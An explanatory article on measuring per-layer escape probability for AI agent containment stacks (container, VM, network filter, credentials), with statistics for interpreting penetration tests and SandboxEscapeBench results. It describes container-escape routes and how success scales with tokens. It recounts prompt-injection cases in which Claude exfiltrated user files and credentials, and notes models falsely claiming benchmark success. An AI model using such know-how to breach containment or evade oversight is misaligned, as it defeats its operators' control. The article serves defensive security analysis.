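# Quantifying per-layer escape probability for AI containment systems

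## What a per-layer escape probability claims

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to run commands, read and write files, and send requests over a network. Nobody can fully predict how an agent will use these tools, so its operators put barriers around it. Each barrier is a containment layer, and all the layers between the agent and the outside make up a containment stack. Getting past one layer is called a breach, and getting past the whole stack is called an escape. A per-layer escape probability is the probability that a specified attacker breaches a specified layer with a specified amount of effort. The attacker may be the contained agent itself, or a human or AI tester standing in for it.

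Engineers want per-layer escape probabilities so they can compare layers, find the weakest one, and judge whether a stack is good enough for a given agent. This works only if they can measure the probability for each layer and combine those probabilities into one for the whole stack.

### An example stack

Consider an agent in a container, inside a virtual machine, behind a network filter, with limited credentials.

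The container is the innermost layer. It gives the agent's programs their own view of files and processes and hides the rest of the machine. Those programs still share the machine's kernel, the core of the operating system, through which every program reaches the hardware. A virtual machine adds its own kernel. An agent that takes control of that kernel still faces the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machine and controls its access to the physical host. The network filter allows traffic only to approved addresses, which limits where the agent can send data or fetch tools from. Limited credentials restrict what the agent can do on other systems, because it cannot steal keys that are kept out of the stack.

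Putting the container inside a virtual machine follows official advice. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) cites the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises that a standard container's isolation is generally not a strong security boundary on its own. The NCSC recommends a hypervisor as the bare minimum, with a container inside it to remove further privileges. The usual reason, given by MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues security weaknesses and defences, is that an operating-system kernel typically has more for an attacker to target than a hypervisor does.

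Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes working versions of all four layers, spread over several products. In the claude.ai chat service, Anthropic's model Claude runs code in a container built with gVisor, which puts a substitute kernel between the agent's code and the real one. Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, runs its code in a virtual machine with its own kernel and file system, and an allowlist limits where its traffic can go. The user's credentials stay on the host, and the virtual machine gets only a token with reduced rights for the session.

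Six main mechanisms isolate the Cowork virtual machine. Two would still work if an agent gained full administrator rights inside it, but the other four depend on the virtual machine's own kernel and would not. Treating the six as separate barriers, each with its own probability, would therefore overstate the protection those four provide.

A probability of escape requires a definition of escape. An outside party showed Anthropic that hidden instructions in a workspace file could lead Claude to upload the user's files to a stranger's account through an address on the allowlist. The filter passed the traffic as its rules required, and the agent never left the virtual machine or breached the container or the hypervisor. This was an escape if the term means that the user's data reaches an outsider, but not if it means that the agent runs code on the host.

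### Defence in depth before AI

People stacked barriers long before AI agents existed. *Defense in Depth*, a history page from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, traces the term to the French and German trench systems of the First World War. *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth* (Drouin, Wagner and colleagues, 2016) dates the military idea to "early in history". Nuclear engineers adopted the idea in the 1950s. In its 1957 report WASH-740, the US Atomic Energy Commission argued that the destruction of a reactor core would not endanger the public "unless two additional lines of defense were also breached".

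Drouin (2016), in *How the NRC Uses a Defense-in-Depth Approach Today to Protect the Public*, separates three properties that people often confuse. Redundancy means more than one component does the same job, such as several pumps where one would be enough. Independence means the pumps have separate pipes and stand in separate compartments. Diversity means the pumps work differently, some by electric motor and some by steam. A plant can have redundancy without the other two, in which case a flood in one room can stop every pump.

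Drouin presents defence in depth as a way to compensate for imperfect knowledge. Designers add layers because they cannot foresee every accident. This is hard to reconcile with putting an exact probability on each layer, and nuclear regulators noticed the tension long ago. *The Role of Defense in Depth in a Risk-Informed Regulatory System* (1999), a letter from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to the NRC's chairman, discusses how to balance defence in depth against probabilistic risk assessment, which calculates the chance of an accident from the chances of smaller failures.

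AI safety writers applied the layered design to a much more powerful attacker about a decade ago. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, proposed a container for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with human-level ability across most tasks. In their design, the AI can probe an outer layer only after it has broken the inner ones, and intrusion detection gives the developers time to shut it down in between. They also warned about routes that skip layers, such as the upload through the approved address, because these "decrease the effective depth" of the system. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, added that developers should combine dissimilar mechanisms, since techniques in the same category tend to share strengths and limitations. They also called for upper and lower bounds on an AI's ability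 to find particular kinds of security flaw at different levels of intelligence, which is close to asking for a per-layer escape probability as a function of capability.

### Multiplying the layers

Per-layer escape probabilities are appealing because multiplying them seems to show that a few fairly ordinary barriers add up to an extremely strong one. If the container, the virtual machine and the network filter each have a breach probability of 1 in 100, multiplying the three gives a 1 in a million chance of escape. Adding a credential limit of the same strength lowers it to 1 in 100 million.

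The exact rule looks different. Write B1, B2 and B3 for the breach of the first, second and third layer. If every way out runs through all three, then

P(escape) = P(B1) × P(B2 given B1) × P(B3 given B1 and B2)

This is the chain rule of probability, and it holds however the layers are related. The second factor is the conditional probability that the attacker breaches the virtual machine, given that the same attacker has already breached the container. The simple product uses the unconditional probability instead, which is valid only if the breaches are independent, meaning that success against one layer doesn't change the probability of success against the next.

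In a nested stack, an agent must escape the container before it can attack the hypervisor, so nobody can observe how often contained agents breach the hypervisor alone. A figure such as 1 in 100 for the virtual machine therefore has to come from a test in which the attacker started inside it with no container to escape. Marchand and colleagues tested containers this way, starting the AI attacker with a working command line inside the container and, in most tasks, administrator rights there. Multiplying the layers' probabilities is valid only if an attacker who got through the inner layer has the same chance against the outer one as a tester who was placed in front of it. But attackers who get through the inner layer tend to be the more skilled ones.

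In a hypothetical case, the chance of breaching the container is still 1 in 100, but an attacker who can breach it has an even chance against each of the next two layers. Then P(escape) = 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0025, or 1 in 400. That is 2,500 times the figure from the simple product, although each layer might still score 1 in 100 when tested against attackers in general. Without any assumption about dependence, the three test results show only that the chance of escape is at most 1 in 100, the chance of breaching the first layer. Even that limit doesn't hold if an attacker has a route that bypasses a layer.

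### What "p = 0.01" leaves out

So far each layer has had a single number, but a statement such as "the container has p = 0.01" is incomplete without the attacker, effort, configuration, unit and date.

The first thing to specify is the attacker, because a barrier that stops one model may not stop a more capable one. Marchand and colleagues specify theirs carefully. It had the goal of escaping and the information that it was in a container, but no information about which weakness was present. It was not monitored and had no need for stealth. They excluded attacks on the hypervisor, attacks through hardware and attempts to persuade human operators. Changing any of these conditions would change the escape probability.

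Effort means the resources spent on the attempt: tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes), time, money, retries or parallel agents. Anthropic gives an example of its effect from a different kind of defence, the model's resistance to instructions that an outsider has planted in its input. On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded roughly 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and around 5–6% of the time after 100 attempts in which the attacker could adapt. The second figure is more than fifty times the first, for the same model on the same benchmark, and it can't be reliably calculated from the first. A hundred independent tries at exactly 0.1% would succeed at least once about 9.5% of the time, which is more than the reported rate. Some targets may be easy to attack while others resist however many attempts are made, or the gap may only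 reflect rounding in the 0.1%.

A container's configuration can matter more than its product name. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that advanced models reliably escape containers with common misconfigurations when told to do so, and that these mistakes arise easily in developer tools and hastily built test set-ups. The label for a measured layer therefore has to include the settings, the software versions and the privileges the operator granted, because "Docker container" alone is too vague.

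The unit of an escape probability is easy to forget. An operator with 1,000 runs a day should expect ten breaches a day if the probability is 0.01 per run, but only one a century if it is 0.01 per year. People quote figures per attempt, per run, per agent and per year, and multiplying figures in different units gives a meaningless number.

Finally, a per-layer escape probability depends on the date, because vendors patch old flaws, researchers publish new ones, and the attackers improve. Marchand and colleagues revised their paper because a model released within two months of its publication had saturated the benchmark.

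The probability can be written as p(c, e), where c is the attacker's capability and e is its effort, with the layer, its configuration, the unit and the date fixed in advance. A layer has a value for each combination of capability and effort, and any test samples only a few of them. Treating capability as a single quantity is a simplification, since an attacker may be good at finding software flaws and poor at manipulating people, abilities that Babcock and colleagues list separately. The probability p(c, e) also covers only the case in which the attacker tries to escape. How often an agent tries to leave its sandbox without being told to is a different quantity, its propensity.

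### Frequency and degree of belief

One ambiguity remains even after all the labels are in place, because "1 in 100" can mean two different things.

A per-layer escape probability of 1% can be a frequency, meaning that over many trials about one in a hundred ends in a breach. This reading suits language models because their output varies from run to run and testers can easily repeat a run. In February 2026 an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code, the company's coding agent, a prompt with instructions to send out secret credentials. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 retries. This 96% rate is a frequency for one prompt in one set-up, and anyone with the same set-up could check it.

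A per-layer escape probability can also be a degree of belief about a fixed object. A particular version of a hypervisor either contains a flaw that a given attacker could find and use, or it does not. An engineer who puts the chance of such a flaw at 1 in 100 is unsure which is true, and running the same software again does not create a new, independent chance that the flaw exists.

The two readings can have very different consequences. Suppose an operator runs 1,000 similar agents against the same hypervisor, all trying to escape. If 0.01 is a frequency and the runs are independent, at least one breach is practically certain (99.996%). If 0.01 is a degree of belief in a flaw that every one of these agents would find, there is a 99% chance of no breaches and a 1% chance of a thousand. The expected number of breaches is ten either way. A hundred runs without a breach would be unremarkable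 under the first reading, with a probability of about 37%, but under the second they would almost prove that this flaw is absent.

Most real cases mix the two. For a single possible flaw, p(c, e) is the probability that the flaw exists in the layer, multiplied by the probability that, if it exists, an attacker with capability c and effort e finds and uses it. Babcock and colleagues searched a public vulnerability database and found that every major virtualization and sandboxing product they looked at had had critical flaws discovered in the previous two years, at a rate that suggested many more would follow. The search was informal and is now nine years old, but it suggests that complex software usually has some flaw, and that the main uncertainty is whether this attacker will find one.

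The container benchmark isolates the second factor because Marchand and colleagues put known weaknesses into each test system. They warn against reading their success rates as the likelihood of compromise in a defended production system. They also warn that a lack of successes at a given token budget does not rule out a vulnerability.

Evidence about the first factor comes largely from track records. At Anthropic, the hypervisor and gVisor, which outsiders had attacked for years, proved dependable, and the part that failed was the network proxy the company had written itself. An engineer might assign 1 in 100 to both kinds of component, but the figure for the long-attacked kind would rest on far more evidence.

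The usual sources of these numbers support different kinds of claims. In a penetration test, specialists attack a system with its owner's permission, and the result mostly informs a belief about that one system. Red-team exercises and benchmarks with AI attackers yield frequencies because testers can repeat them. Honeypots, which are decoy systems or false exits that record whoever uses them, count attempts, so they are better evidence of the propensity to attempt escape than of a real layer's strength. Incident reports count the breaches that somebody noticed, often without recording how many runs had no breach. A fault tree is a diagram that derives the probability of an unwanted event from combinations of smaller failures, so it can produce a figure for the whole stack only after someone has supplied figures for the parts.

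## What penetration tests can show about a barrier

The owner who commissions a penetration test chooses the testers, who may be people or AI agents. The owner also sets a scope (which parts the testers may attack and how) and a budget (such as working days for people, or runs and tokens for agents). If the hypervisor is out of scope, the test gives no evidence about it, and a week of testing gives no direct evidence about what an attacker could do in a year.

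Owners commission penetration tests mainly to find and fix flaws, which makes the results hard to use as measurements. If the testers get through, the owner patches the flaw, so the report describes an old version of the layer and the new version is untested. If the testers don't get through, the owner has only a count of failed attempts from which to estimate the chance that the next attempt will succeed.

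### The rule of three

Suppose testers make n attempts on a container and all of them fail. Suppose also that every attempt has the same probability p of success, whatever happened on the others. The probability of n failures in a row is then (1 − p)^n. Any p below 1 could produce such a run, but a large p makes a long run very unlikely. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which the run would have had only a 5% chance:

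(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the bound is about 3/n, which is why statisticians call it the rule of three.

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. They credited the formula to Hanley and gave it for n above 30. For shorter runs, the exact equation gives an upper bound of 26% after ten failed attempts and 95% after one.

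The small-n figures matter when the testers are human. If a team of specialists spends two weeks on a hypervisor and gives up, the owner could count this as one failed attempt or several hundred. Because the same people were trying the same ideas throughout, counting every command as an attempt would produce a very low bound on the escape probability from very little evidence. AI agents can make many more attempts, but 500 runs of one model may also repeat a few ideas many times.

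If 500 independent attempts all fail, the upper bound on the probability of a breach is 0.6% per attempt. At that rate, the probability of at least one breach in 1,000 further attempts is 1 − 0.994^1000, or 99.8%. So 500 failed attempts can't rule out that the layer would almost certainly be breached within the next 1,000.

Reading 99.8% as a forecast would be a mistake. Someone who initially treated every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely would, after 500 failed attempts, put the chance of a breach in the next 1,000 at about two in three. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious 95% bounds may lead to worse predictions and decisions later. It recommends being "candid" instead, by including all the available information in the starting assumptions. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that combining several rule-of-three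 bounds makes the result more pessimistic than the 5% level implies. An engineer who multiplied such bounds for four layers would get a number with no clear confidence level, even if the layers were independent.

Showing that a breach rate is very low takes many tests. To show a rate of at most 1 in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 failed attempts and no successes. An operator with 1,000 runs a day might want at most a 1% chance of a breach in a year, even if the AI tries to escape on every run. Showing that would take about 109 million failed attempts and no successes.

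These figures also hold only if future attempts resemble the tested ones. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that predicting from test data is extrapolation, so the test cases must be statistically representative of real use. They were writing about ordinary software, whose inputs mostly come from sensors or from users with no wish to break it, whereas an attacker chooses its inputs. If one request in a billion makes a network filter fail, ordinary traffic may never contain that request, but an attacker who understands the filter may send it on the first attempt.

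The bound changes when an attempt succeeds and the owner fixes the flaw. The owner could discard the record and start counting from zero. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) cites a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright that it is more cautious to keep the whole record, including the breach, and assume that the fix changed nothing. One breach in 500 attempts then raises the bound from 0.6% to about 0.95%. This is not the most pessimistic assumption, because a fix can also do damage. Littlewood and Strigini note that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make software, and that in some large systems a fix eventually becomes as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

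### A flaw that exists or does not

The rule of three treats every attempt as a new draw with the same odds. The flaw-exists model starts instead from uncertainty about whether the software has a usable flaw at all, and it needs two numbers. One is q, the probability before any test that the layer contains a flaw this attacker could use. The other is s, the probability that a single attempt succeeds if the flaw is there. Without a flaw, every attempt fails. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives

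q after n failures = q(1 − s)^n / [q(1 − s)^n + (1 − q)]

If q = 0.3 and s = 0.02, the probability that 100 attempts all miss an existing flaw is 0.98^100, or about 13%. The chance that the flaw exists and all 100 attempts miss it is therefore 0.3 × 0.13, or about 0.04. The chance that there is no flaw, in which case all 100 attempts are certain to fail, is 0.7. Dividing 0.04 by the total of 0.04 + 0.7 = 0.74 gives an updated q of about 5.4%. If the flaw exists, the same attacker will almost certainly succeed within 1,000 more attempts, so the chance of at least one breach in those attempts is also about 5%.

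The constant-rate model gives a very different result for the same 100 failed attempts. If every value of p was equally likely at the start, the chance of a breach in the next 1,000 attempts is about 91%. Most of the difference comes from the starting assumptions, called the prior. The flaw-exists model began with a 70% chance that the layer had no usable flaw, while the constant-rate model's uniform prior gives no weight to a rate of exactly zero.

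Changing the prior within the flaw-exists model matters almost as much. Raising q from 0.3 to 0.9 increases the chance of a later breach from 5% to 54%. A high q is plausible for complex software, because Babcock and colleagues found recent critical flaws in every major sandboxing product they checked.

A less skilled attacker, with a lower s, can leave the owner facing more risk after failed attempts, because those failures reveal less about the layer. If s is 0.001, 100 attempts barely test the layer, and q falls only from 30% to 28%. The chance of a breach in the next 1,000 attempts is then about 18%, more than three times the figure for s = 0.02. Estimating s requires watching the attacker work on layers with known flaws, which benchmarks with planted weaknesses allow. An ordinary penetration test doesn't include that step.

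None of these results transfers to a stronger attacker. The rule of three bounds the success rate of the testers who took part, and q covers only flaws they could use. Suppose the layer also has a 30% chance of containing a subtler flaw the testers could never exploit. Its presence would not have affected their results, so their 100 failures do not change that 30%. An attacker who can use the subtler flaw in 2% of attempts then has at least a 30% chance of a breach in 1,000 attempts.

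### How far testing can go

Engineers working on software for aircraft and nuclear reactors encountered the limits of testing decades ago. In their work, "failure" means that the software failed, which corresponds to a breach here. A correct response from the software corresponds to a failed attack.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a failure probability of one in a billion over a ten-hour mission, a typical requirement for life-critical systems. Such a system would run for about ten billion hours on average before failing. Observing a single failure would take around 1.1 million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies, and one failure is far too few for a confident estimate.

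Butler and Finelli also asked whether finding and fixing bugs could shorten the testing time. Reliability growth models extrapolate from the failure rates that testers see as they fix each bug. In one program from an earlier experiment, the failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to meet the requirement, and finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years.

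They found one favourable case, in which a system receives only one input a month in service and a test takes a tenth of a second. The expected test time then falls to 16 days. A containment layer may be similar, because contained agents may seldom try to get out, testers can run many attempts in parallel, and an owner may accept an escape probability of 1 in 10,000. But the faster testing is valid only if the test inputs come from the same population as the real ones, and an attacker looking for a weakness does not send a random sample.

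Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, they derive

P(no failure for a further time t) = t0 / (t0 + t)

where t0 is the failure-free time so far. A system that has run for t0 hours without failing has only an even chance of another t0. Applied to attacks, 30,000 failed attempts would give even odds that the next 30,000 also fail.

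An observer can claim more only by starting with a more favourable belief. Littlewood and Strigini consider someone who tests a system for 1,000 hours and wants to conclude that it has a 50% chance of surviving another million. Before the test, this person must have believed that the chance of surviving a million hours was about 46%. The test raises it to 50%, so almost all of the final confidence comes from the prior belief.

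Removing faults also brings diminishing returns. In test data that Littlewood and Strigini report for a command-and-control system, total test time after 40 failures was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times. Testers tend to find the frequent faults first, which leaves the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Such rare faults still matter for security, because someone who reads the code may find in an afternoon a fault that random inputs would take centuries to trigger.

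Their paper also mentions a British nuclear guideline that barred engineers from assuming a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 per demand for safety-critical software. Readers later took figures like this for a general limit on what testing can show. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) denied having set one, since the limit depends on the system and the available evidence, but they stood by their main message. They wrote that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, which made other doubts more important, such as whether the test equipment and the program that judges the results can be trusted. In a container test, a faulty checker could record a breach as a failed attempt, and more runs would not correct the error.

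### Worst-case priors

If the answer depends so much on the prior, an engineer can use conservative Bayesian inference. The engineer states only the beliefs that he or she can defend, such as a 70% chance that the layer has no usable flaw. Many priors fit such a partial statement. The method updates all of them on the test results and reports the most pessimistic conclusion.

If the engineer keeps q = 0.3 from the earlier example but does not assume a value for s, a formula from Salako and Muhammad gives the value that makes a breach most likely. After 100 failed attempts, and with 1,000 more to come, that value is about 0.27% per attempt. A flaw with this s has a 76% chance of going unnoticed in the 100 tests and a 93% chance of being exploited during the next 1,000 attempts. The probability of a breach is then 23%. This is four times the figure for s = 0.02, but it is an upper bound for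 any value of s.

The table gives the chance of at least one breach in the next 1,000 attempts by the same attacker, under the different assumptions.

| Assumption | After 100 failures | After 1,000 failures | After 10,000 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate, at the 95% upper bound | almost 100% | 95% | 26% |
| Constant rate, uniform prior | 91% | 50% | 9% |
| Possible flaw, q = 0.9, s = 0.02 | 54% | almost 0% | almost 0% |
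| Possible flaw, q = 0.3, worst s | 23% | 9% | 1.3% |
| Possible flaw, q = 0.3, s = 0.02 | 5% | almost 0% | almost 0% |

More testing lowers every figure, but they all still depend heavily on the assumptions after 1,000 failed attempts. The figures of almost 0% are also doubtful, because they rely on the engineer being right that 2% of attempts would succeed against any usable flaw.

This kind of caution requires a lot of testing. In an example from Salako and Muhammad, an engineer with a uniform prior needs 4,602 correct responses in a row to be 99% confident that the next 46 will also be correct. An engineer who commits only to a few probabilities taken from that same prior needs about 39,000 to 47,000. If the engineer's only stated belief is a 70% chance that the software has no flaw, a single failure rules out the flawless case, and no later run of successes will support any claim about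 the future. To avoid this, the engineer also needs a belief, backed by evidence, that the software is very reliable even if it isn't perfect.

Bishop and Bloomfield derived a bound that suits tests in which the owner fixes flaws as they are found. If software starts with N faults, its expected failure rate after a usage time t is at most N/(e × t), where e is about 2.718. A fault that often causes failures will probably have been fixed by then, and one that very rarely does adds little to the failure rate, so the faults that add most are those between these extremes. If each attempt counts as one unit of time, a layer that began with ten usable flaws would have an expected breach rate of at most about 0.7% per attempt after 500 attempts, provided every fix worked. The engineer has to guess the number of flaws, which may be easier than guessing how hard each one is to use.

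Conservative Bayesian inference also has weaknesses. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) shows that no single prior is the worst for every question. An engineer who reuses the worst prior for one question on another will get an overly optimistic answer. Salako and Muhammad's calculation also assumes the outcomes are independent, and they cite earlier work in which small departures from independence had a significant effect. This is a concern when the same AI model makes every attempt.

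The method also needs a value for q, which the test can't supply. Littlewood and Strigini argued in 2011 that good development practice, including proofs that software is free of bugs, is evidence about the probability of perfection and says little about any particular failure rate above zero. In the flaw-exists model, the probability of perfection is 1 − q. *The HACMS program*, a review of work on mathematically verified software, describes how the programming-language researcher John Regehr tested compilers, which translate source code into machine code, with randomly generated programs. CompCert, a compiler with a proof of correctness, was the only one in which six CPU-years of testing found no wrong-code errors. The tests did find bugs in its unverified front end and in its model of the hardware, where the proof's assumptions were wrong. For a containment layer, a proof could justify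 a much lower q than any feasible number of failed attacks could, but only for the parts and the kinds of attack it covers.

### Whether anyone can show that a barrier is secure

Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, points out that one successful attack shows that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that it is secure, however much testing is done, because a successful attack may not have happened yet. Herley mentions that he has used a six-character lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident. That record doesn't prove that the password is safe or refute the prediction that an attacker will eventually guess it.

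Herley also argues that new information can add defences to the list but never remove one. A successful attack shows that a measure is not sufficient, but showing that a measure is unnecessary would require finding a system that is secure without it, and nobody can observe that a system is secure. The NCSC's advice to treat a hypervisor as the bare minimum is open to this objection if it means that anything less is insecure, since years of trouble-free use of plain containers would not count against it. Backup layers are especially hard to judge by results because they make a difference only when other layers fail. Herley compares them to lifeboats on a ship.

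The argument is convincing for claims with no time limit and no stated attacker, but much weaker against a per-layer escape probability. Herley himself explains that a prediction with a time limit can turn out to be false, and that a claimed security improvement becomes testable once someone states the conditions in which it should appear. If an engineer claims that a given agent, with a given budget, breaches a given container in at most 1% of attempts, three breaches in 20 independent attempts would be strong evidence against the claim, since a rate of 1% would produce that many only about once in 1,000 such tests. By the rule of three, 300 attempts without a breach would support it. The engineer could also test a version of the advice about hypervisors by comparing how often the same agent breaches containers with and without one.

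Herley writes that probabilities are very useful in practice if analysts assume realistic limits on what attackers can do, know and spend. Those limits are hard to state for AI attackers, and they change.

*Guarantees in Security* (2024) proposes that security claims should develop through counterexamples, as Karl Popper thought scientific theories do. A breach in a penetration test is such a counterexample. It shows the owner which claim was too broad, so they can fix the layer or narrow the claim.

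Part of Herley's asymmetry remains even when the attacker and the effort are specified. If a tester breaches a layer, an attacker with at least as much effort available and at least the same ability in every relevant skill could presumably breach that version too. A tester's failure is evidence only about attackers who are no better than the tester. An owner who expects stronger attackers next year can therefore rely on this year's breaches as evidence that an unpatched layer is weak, but not in the same way on this year's failed attempts as evidence that it is strong.

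## Success rates of AI agents told to escape

In the flaw-exists model, s is the chance that one attempt succeeds against a usable flaw. Benchmarks with planted weaknesses can provide a value for s. Marchand and colleagues, from the University of Oxford and AISI, released SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark of this kind for containers, in March 2026 and later revised the paper for ICML, a machine-learning conference.

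### How SandboxEscapeBench works

SandboxEscapeBench tests whether an AI agent can break out of a container. It runs each container inside a virtual machine with no known vulnerabilities, which serves as a second barrier. The agent types commands in the container, and a file outside the container, in the virtual machine, holds a secret string called the flag. Marchand and colleagues say the agent has escaped if it reads the flag, though it has breached only the container and is still inside the virtual machine.

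The benchmark has 18 tasks, each with a known weakness that the researchers planted. Four are in the orchestration software, which manages groups of containers across machines. Eight are in the runtime, which starts each container and sets its privileges, and six are in the kernel. The researchers call these three parts layers, but together they form one containment layer, the container. Some weaknesses are configuration mistakes, such as excessive privileges, and others are published flaws in old software. No task requires a zero-day, a vulnerability unknown to the people who could fix it. The researchers wrote a working solution for every task to check that an agent could solve it.

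A security expert graded the tasks from 1 to 5 by how long a specialist would need. Grade 1 tasks should take less than ten minutes and grade 5 tasks one to two hours. Grades 1, 2 and 5 have three tasks each, grade 3 has seven and grade 4 has two. Two more experts later graded the tasks independently. Each pair of experts agreed on only 9 to 11 of the 18 grades, but they never differed by more than two grades.

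Each model had five runs per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per run. A run succeeded only if the agent submitted the exact flag. This rule mattered because some models falsely claimed success. DeepSeek-R1 submitted a wrong flag 21 times per run on average.

### First results

Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, the strongest of the first nine models, succeeded in every run of the easy tasks at grades 1 and 2, a rate of 1.00 with a 95% confidence interval of [0.80, 1.00] at each grade. At grade 3, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 both had a rate of 0.40 [0.26, 0.56]. Marchand and colleagues reported no successes by any model at grades 4 and 5. According to AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, every successful breakout used a weakness that was already public.

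The grade 3 interval is calculated as if Opus 4.5's 35 runs were independent and equally likely to succeed, which they clearly were not. All 14 successes came from the 15 runs on three of the seven tasks, and all 20 runs on the other four tasks failed. GPT-5 also succeeded only on those three tasks. Repeating the benchmark on the same seven tasks would probably give a rate closer to 0.40 than the interval suggests, but a different set of grade 3 weaknesses could give a very different rate. Counting each task once gives three successes out of seven, with an interval of roughly 0.16 to 0.75.

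A model that fails a task five times may still be able to solve it, since an agent that breaches a container in 30% of runs would fail five times in a row about 17% of the time.

### Success per run and success at least once

For the revised paper, Marchand and colleagues tested later models and raised the budget to 100 million tokens per run. The table shows some of their results from both rounds of testing. The last column gives the number of tasks with at least one recorded success.

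| Model | Tokens per run | Share of runs that succeeded | Tasks solved at least once, of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.5 million | 0.18 [0.11, 0.27] | 4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.5 million | 0.27 [0.19, 0.37] | 6 |
| GPT-5 | 2.5 million | 0.49 [0.39, 0.60] | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 million | 0.52 [0.42, 0.63] | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | 0.64 [0.54, 0.74] | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 0.66 [0.55, 0.75] | 14 |
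| GPT-5.4 Pro | 100 million | 0.68 [0.57, 0.77] | 14 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | 0.84 [0.76, 0.91] | 18 |

The last column is a form of pass@k, the share of tasks solved at least once in k tries, with k = 5. For a single task with a constant success probability p and independent runs, the chance of at least one success in k runs is

1 − (1 − p)^k

This formula gives the wrong answer if p is an average over different tasks. With p = 0.52, it predicts that Opus 4.5 would solve over 97% of tasks at least once in five runs, but Opus 4.5 solved only 10 of 18 (56%). It solved some tasks nearly every time and others never, so the extra runs added little. Models can also rank differently by success rate per run than by number of tasks solved at least once. GPT-5.5 had the lowest rate per run of the four later models but solved more tasks than Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4 Pro.

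An operator who gives an agent a single run needs the success rate per run. If the agent can retry, or if many copies run in parallel, the operator needs pass@k for k much larger than five. Mythos Preview succeeded in one of five runs on one grade 4 task. If its true success rate on that task is 0.2, the chance of at least one breach in ten runs is 89%. But the interval for that rate is [0.04, 0.62], so the chance over ten runs could be from about 34% to almost 100%.

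As worded, one comparison in the revised paper mixes up these measures. To show how quickly models had improved, Marchand and colleagues write that Opus 4.5 succeeded on 56% of samples and that Mythos Preview succeeded at least once on 100%. Elsewhere they use "sample" to mean a single run, so the sentence seems to compare a per-run rate with pass@5, which would exaggerate the improvement.

The 56% reported for Opus 4.5 is probably a mislabeled pass@5 score, since the model solved 10 of the 18 tasks at least once. That would make the comparison with 100% fairer than it looks. The figure matches neither of the reported rates per run. The discussion of the first results gives 0.49 (44 successes in 90 runs), and the revised results give 0.52 (44 successes in 84 runs, because six runs are missing). The two totals of 44 also cover different successes, since the revised results include two on a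 grade 5 task, where the first results had none.

Mythos Preview did much better than Opus 4.5 on both measures, with 0.84 against 0.52 per run and 18 tasks against 10. But it also had 40 times as many tokens per run, so the difference could reflect greater capability, greater effort or both.

### Crashed sandboxes

In all 14 of Mythos Preview's failed runs, the agent's own attack crashed the container or the virtual machine, and the agent could no longer run commands. Crashes also occurred in 47% to 65% of the failed runs of the other three later models. The crashes tended to happen early, at a median of 11% of the way through the run.

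Mythos Preview therefore succeeded in every run in which the sandbox kept working. Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failure because in a real deployment it would attract attention and end the attempt. This makes sense for a monitored system but doesn't fit well with their threat model, which otherwise assumes no monitoring. If an operator's software automatically restarts crashed containers and runs the agent again, the attacker loses only one try to a crash. The 100% rate of success within five runs would then be a better guide than 0.84.

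Half of Mythos Preview's 14 failures were on the two grade 4 tasks, where its success rate was 0.30, compared with 0.87 at grade 5. GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 had no successes at grade 4 and a success rate of 0.47 at grade 5. The time a human specialist would need is therefore a poor guide to which weaknesses an AI agent can use.

### The effect of more tokens

Success rates on the benchmark rise roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each tenfold increase in the token budget adds about the same number of percentage points. Marchand and colleagues derived this curve by calculating the share of runs that had succeeded by each token count. The curve shows how p(c, e) changes as effort grows and capability stays fixed.

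The smooth curve is an average over many weaknesses and may not describe any one of them. Suppose a benchmark has ten weaknesses, the first of which takes an agent 10,000 tokens to exploit, and each of the others takes twice as many as the one before. Each doubling of the budget lets the agent exploit one more weakness, so the average success rate rises in a straight line when the budget is plotted on a logarithmic scale. But the agent's chance of exploiting any single weakness jumps from 0 to 1 once the budget is large enough. An operator whose container has only the fifth weakness would see every attempt fail at 150,000 tokens and every attempt succeed at 170,000.

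On some of the real tasks, the successful runs all used a similar number of tokens, which suggests that a run needs a minimum number of tokens to succeed, so one longer run helps more than several short ones. On others, the successful runs varied widely in length, and an attacker might do better with many short runs in parallel. Two attackers with the same model and total number of tokens can therefore have different chances of a breach, depending on how they divide the tokens among runs.

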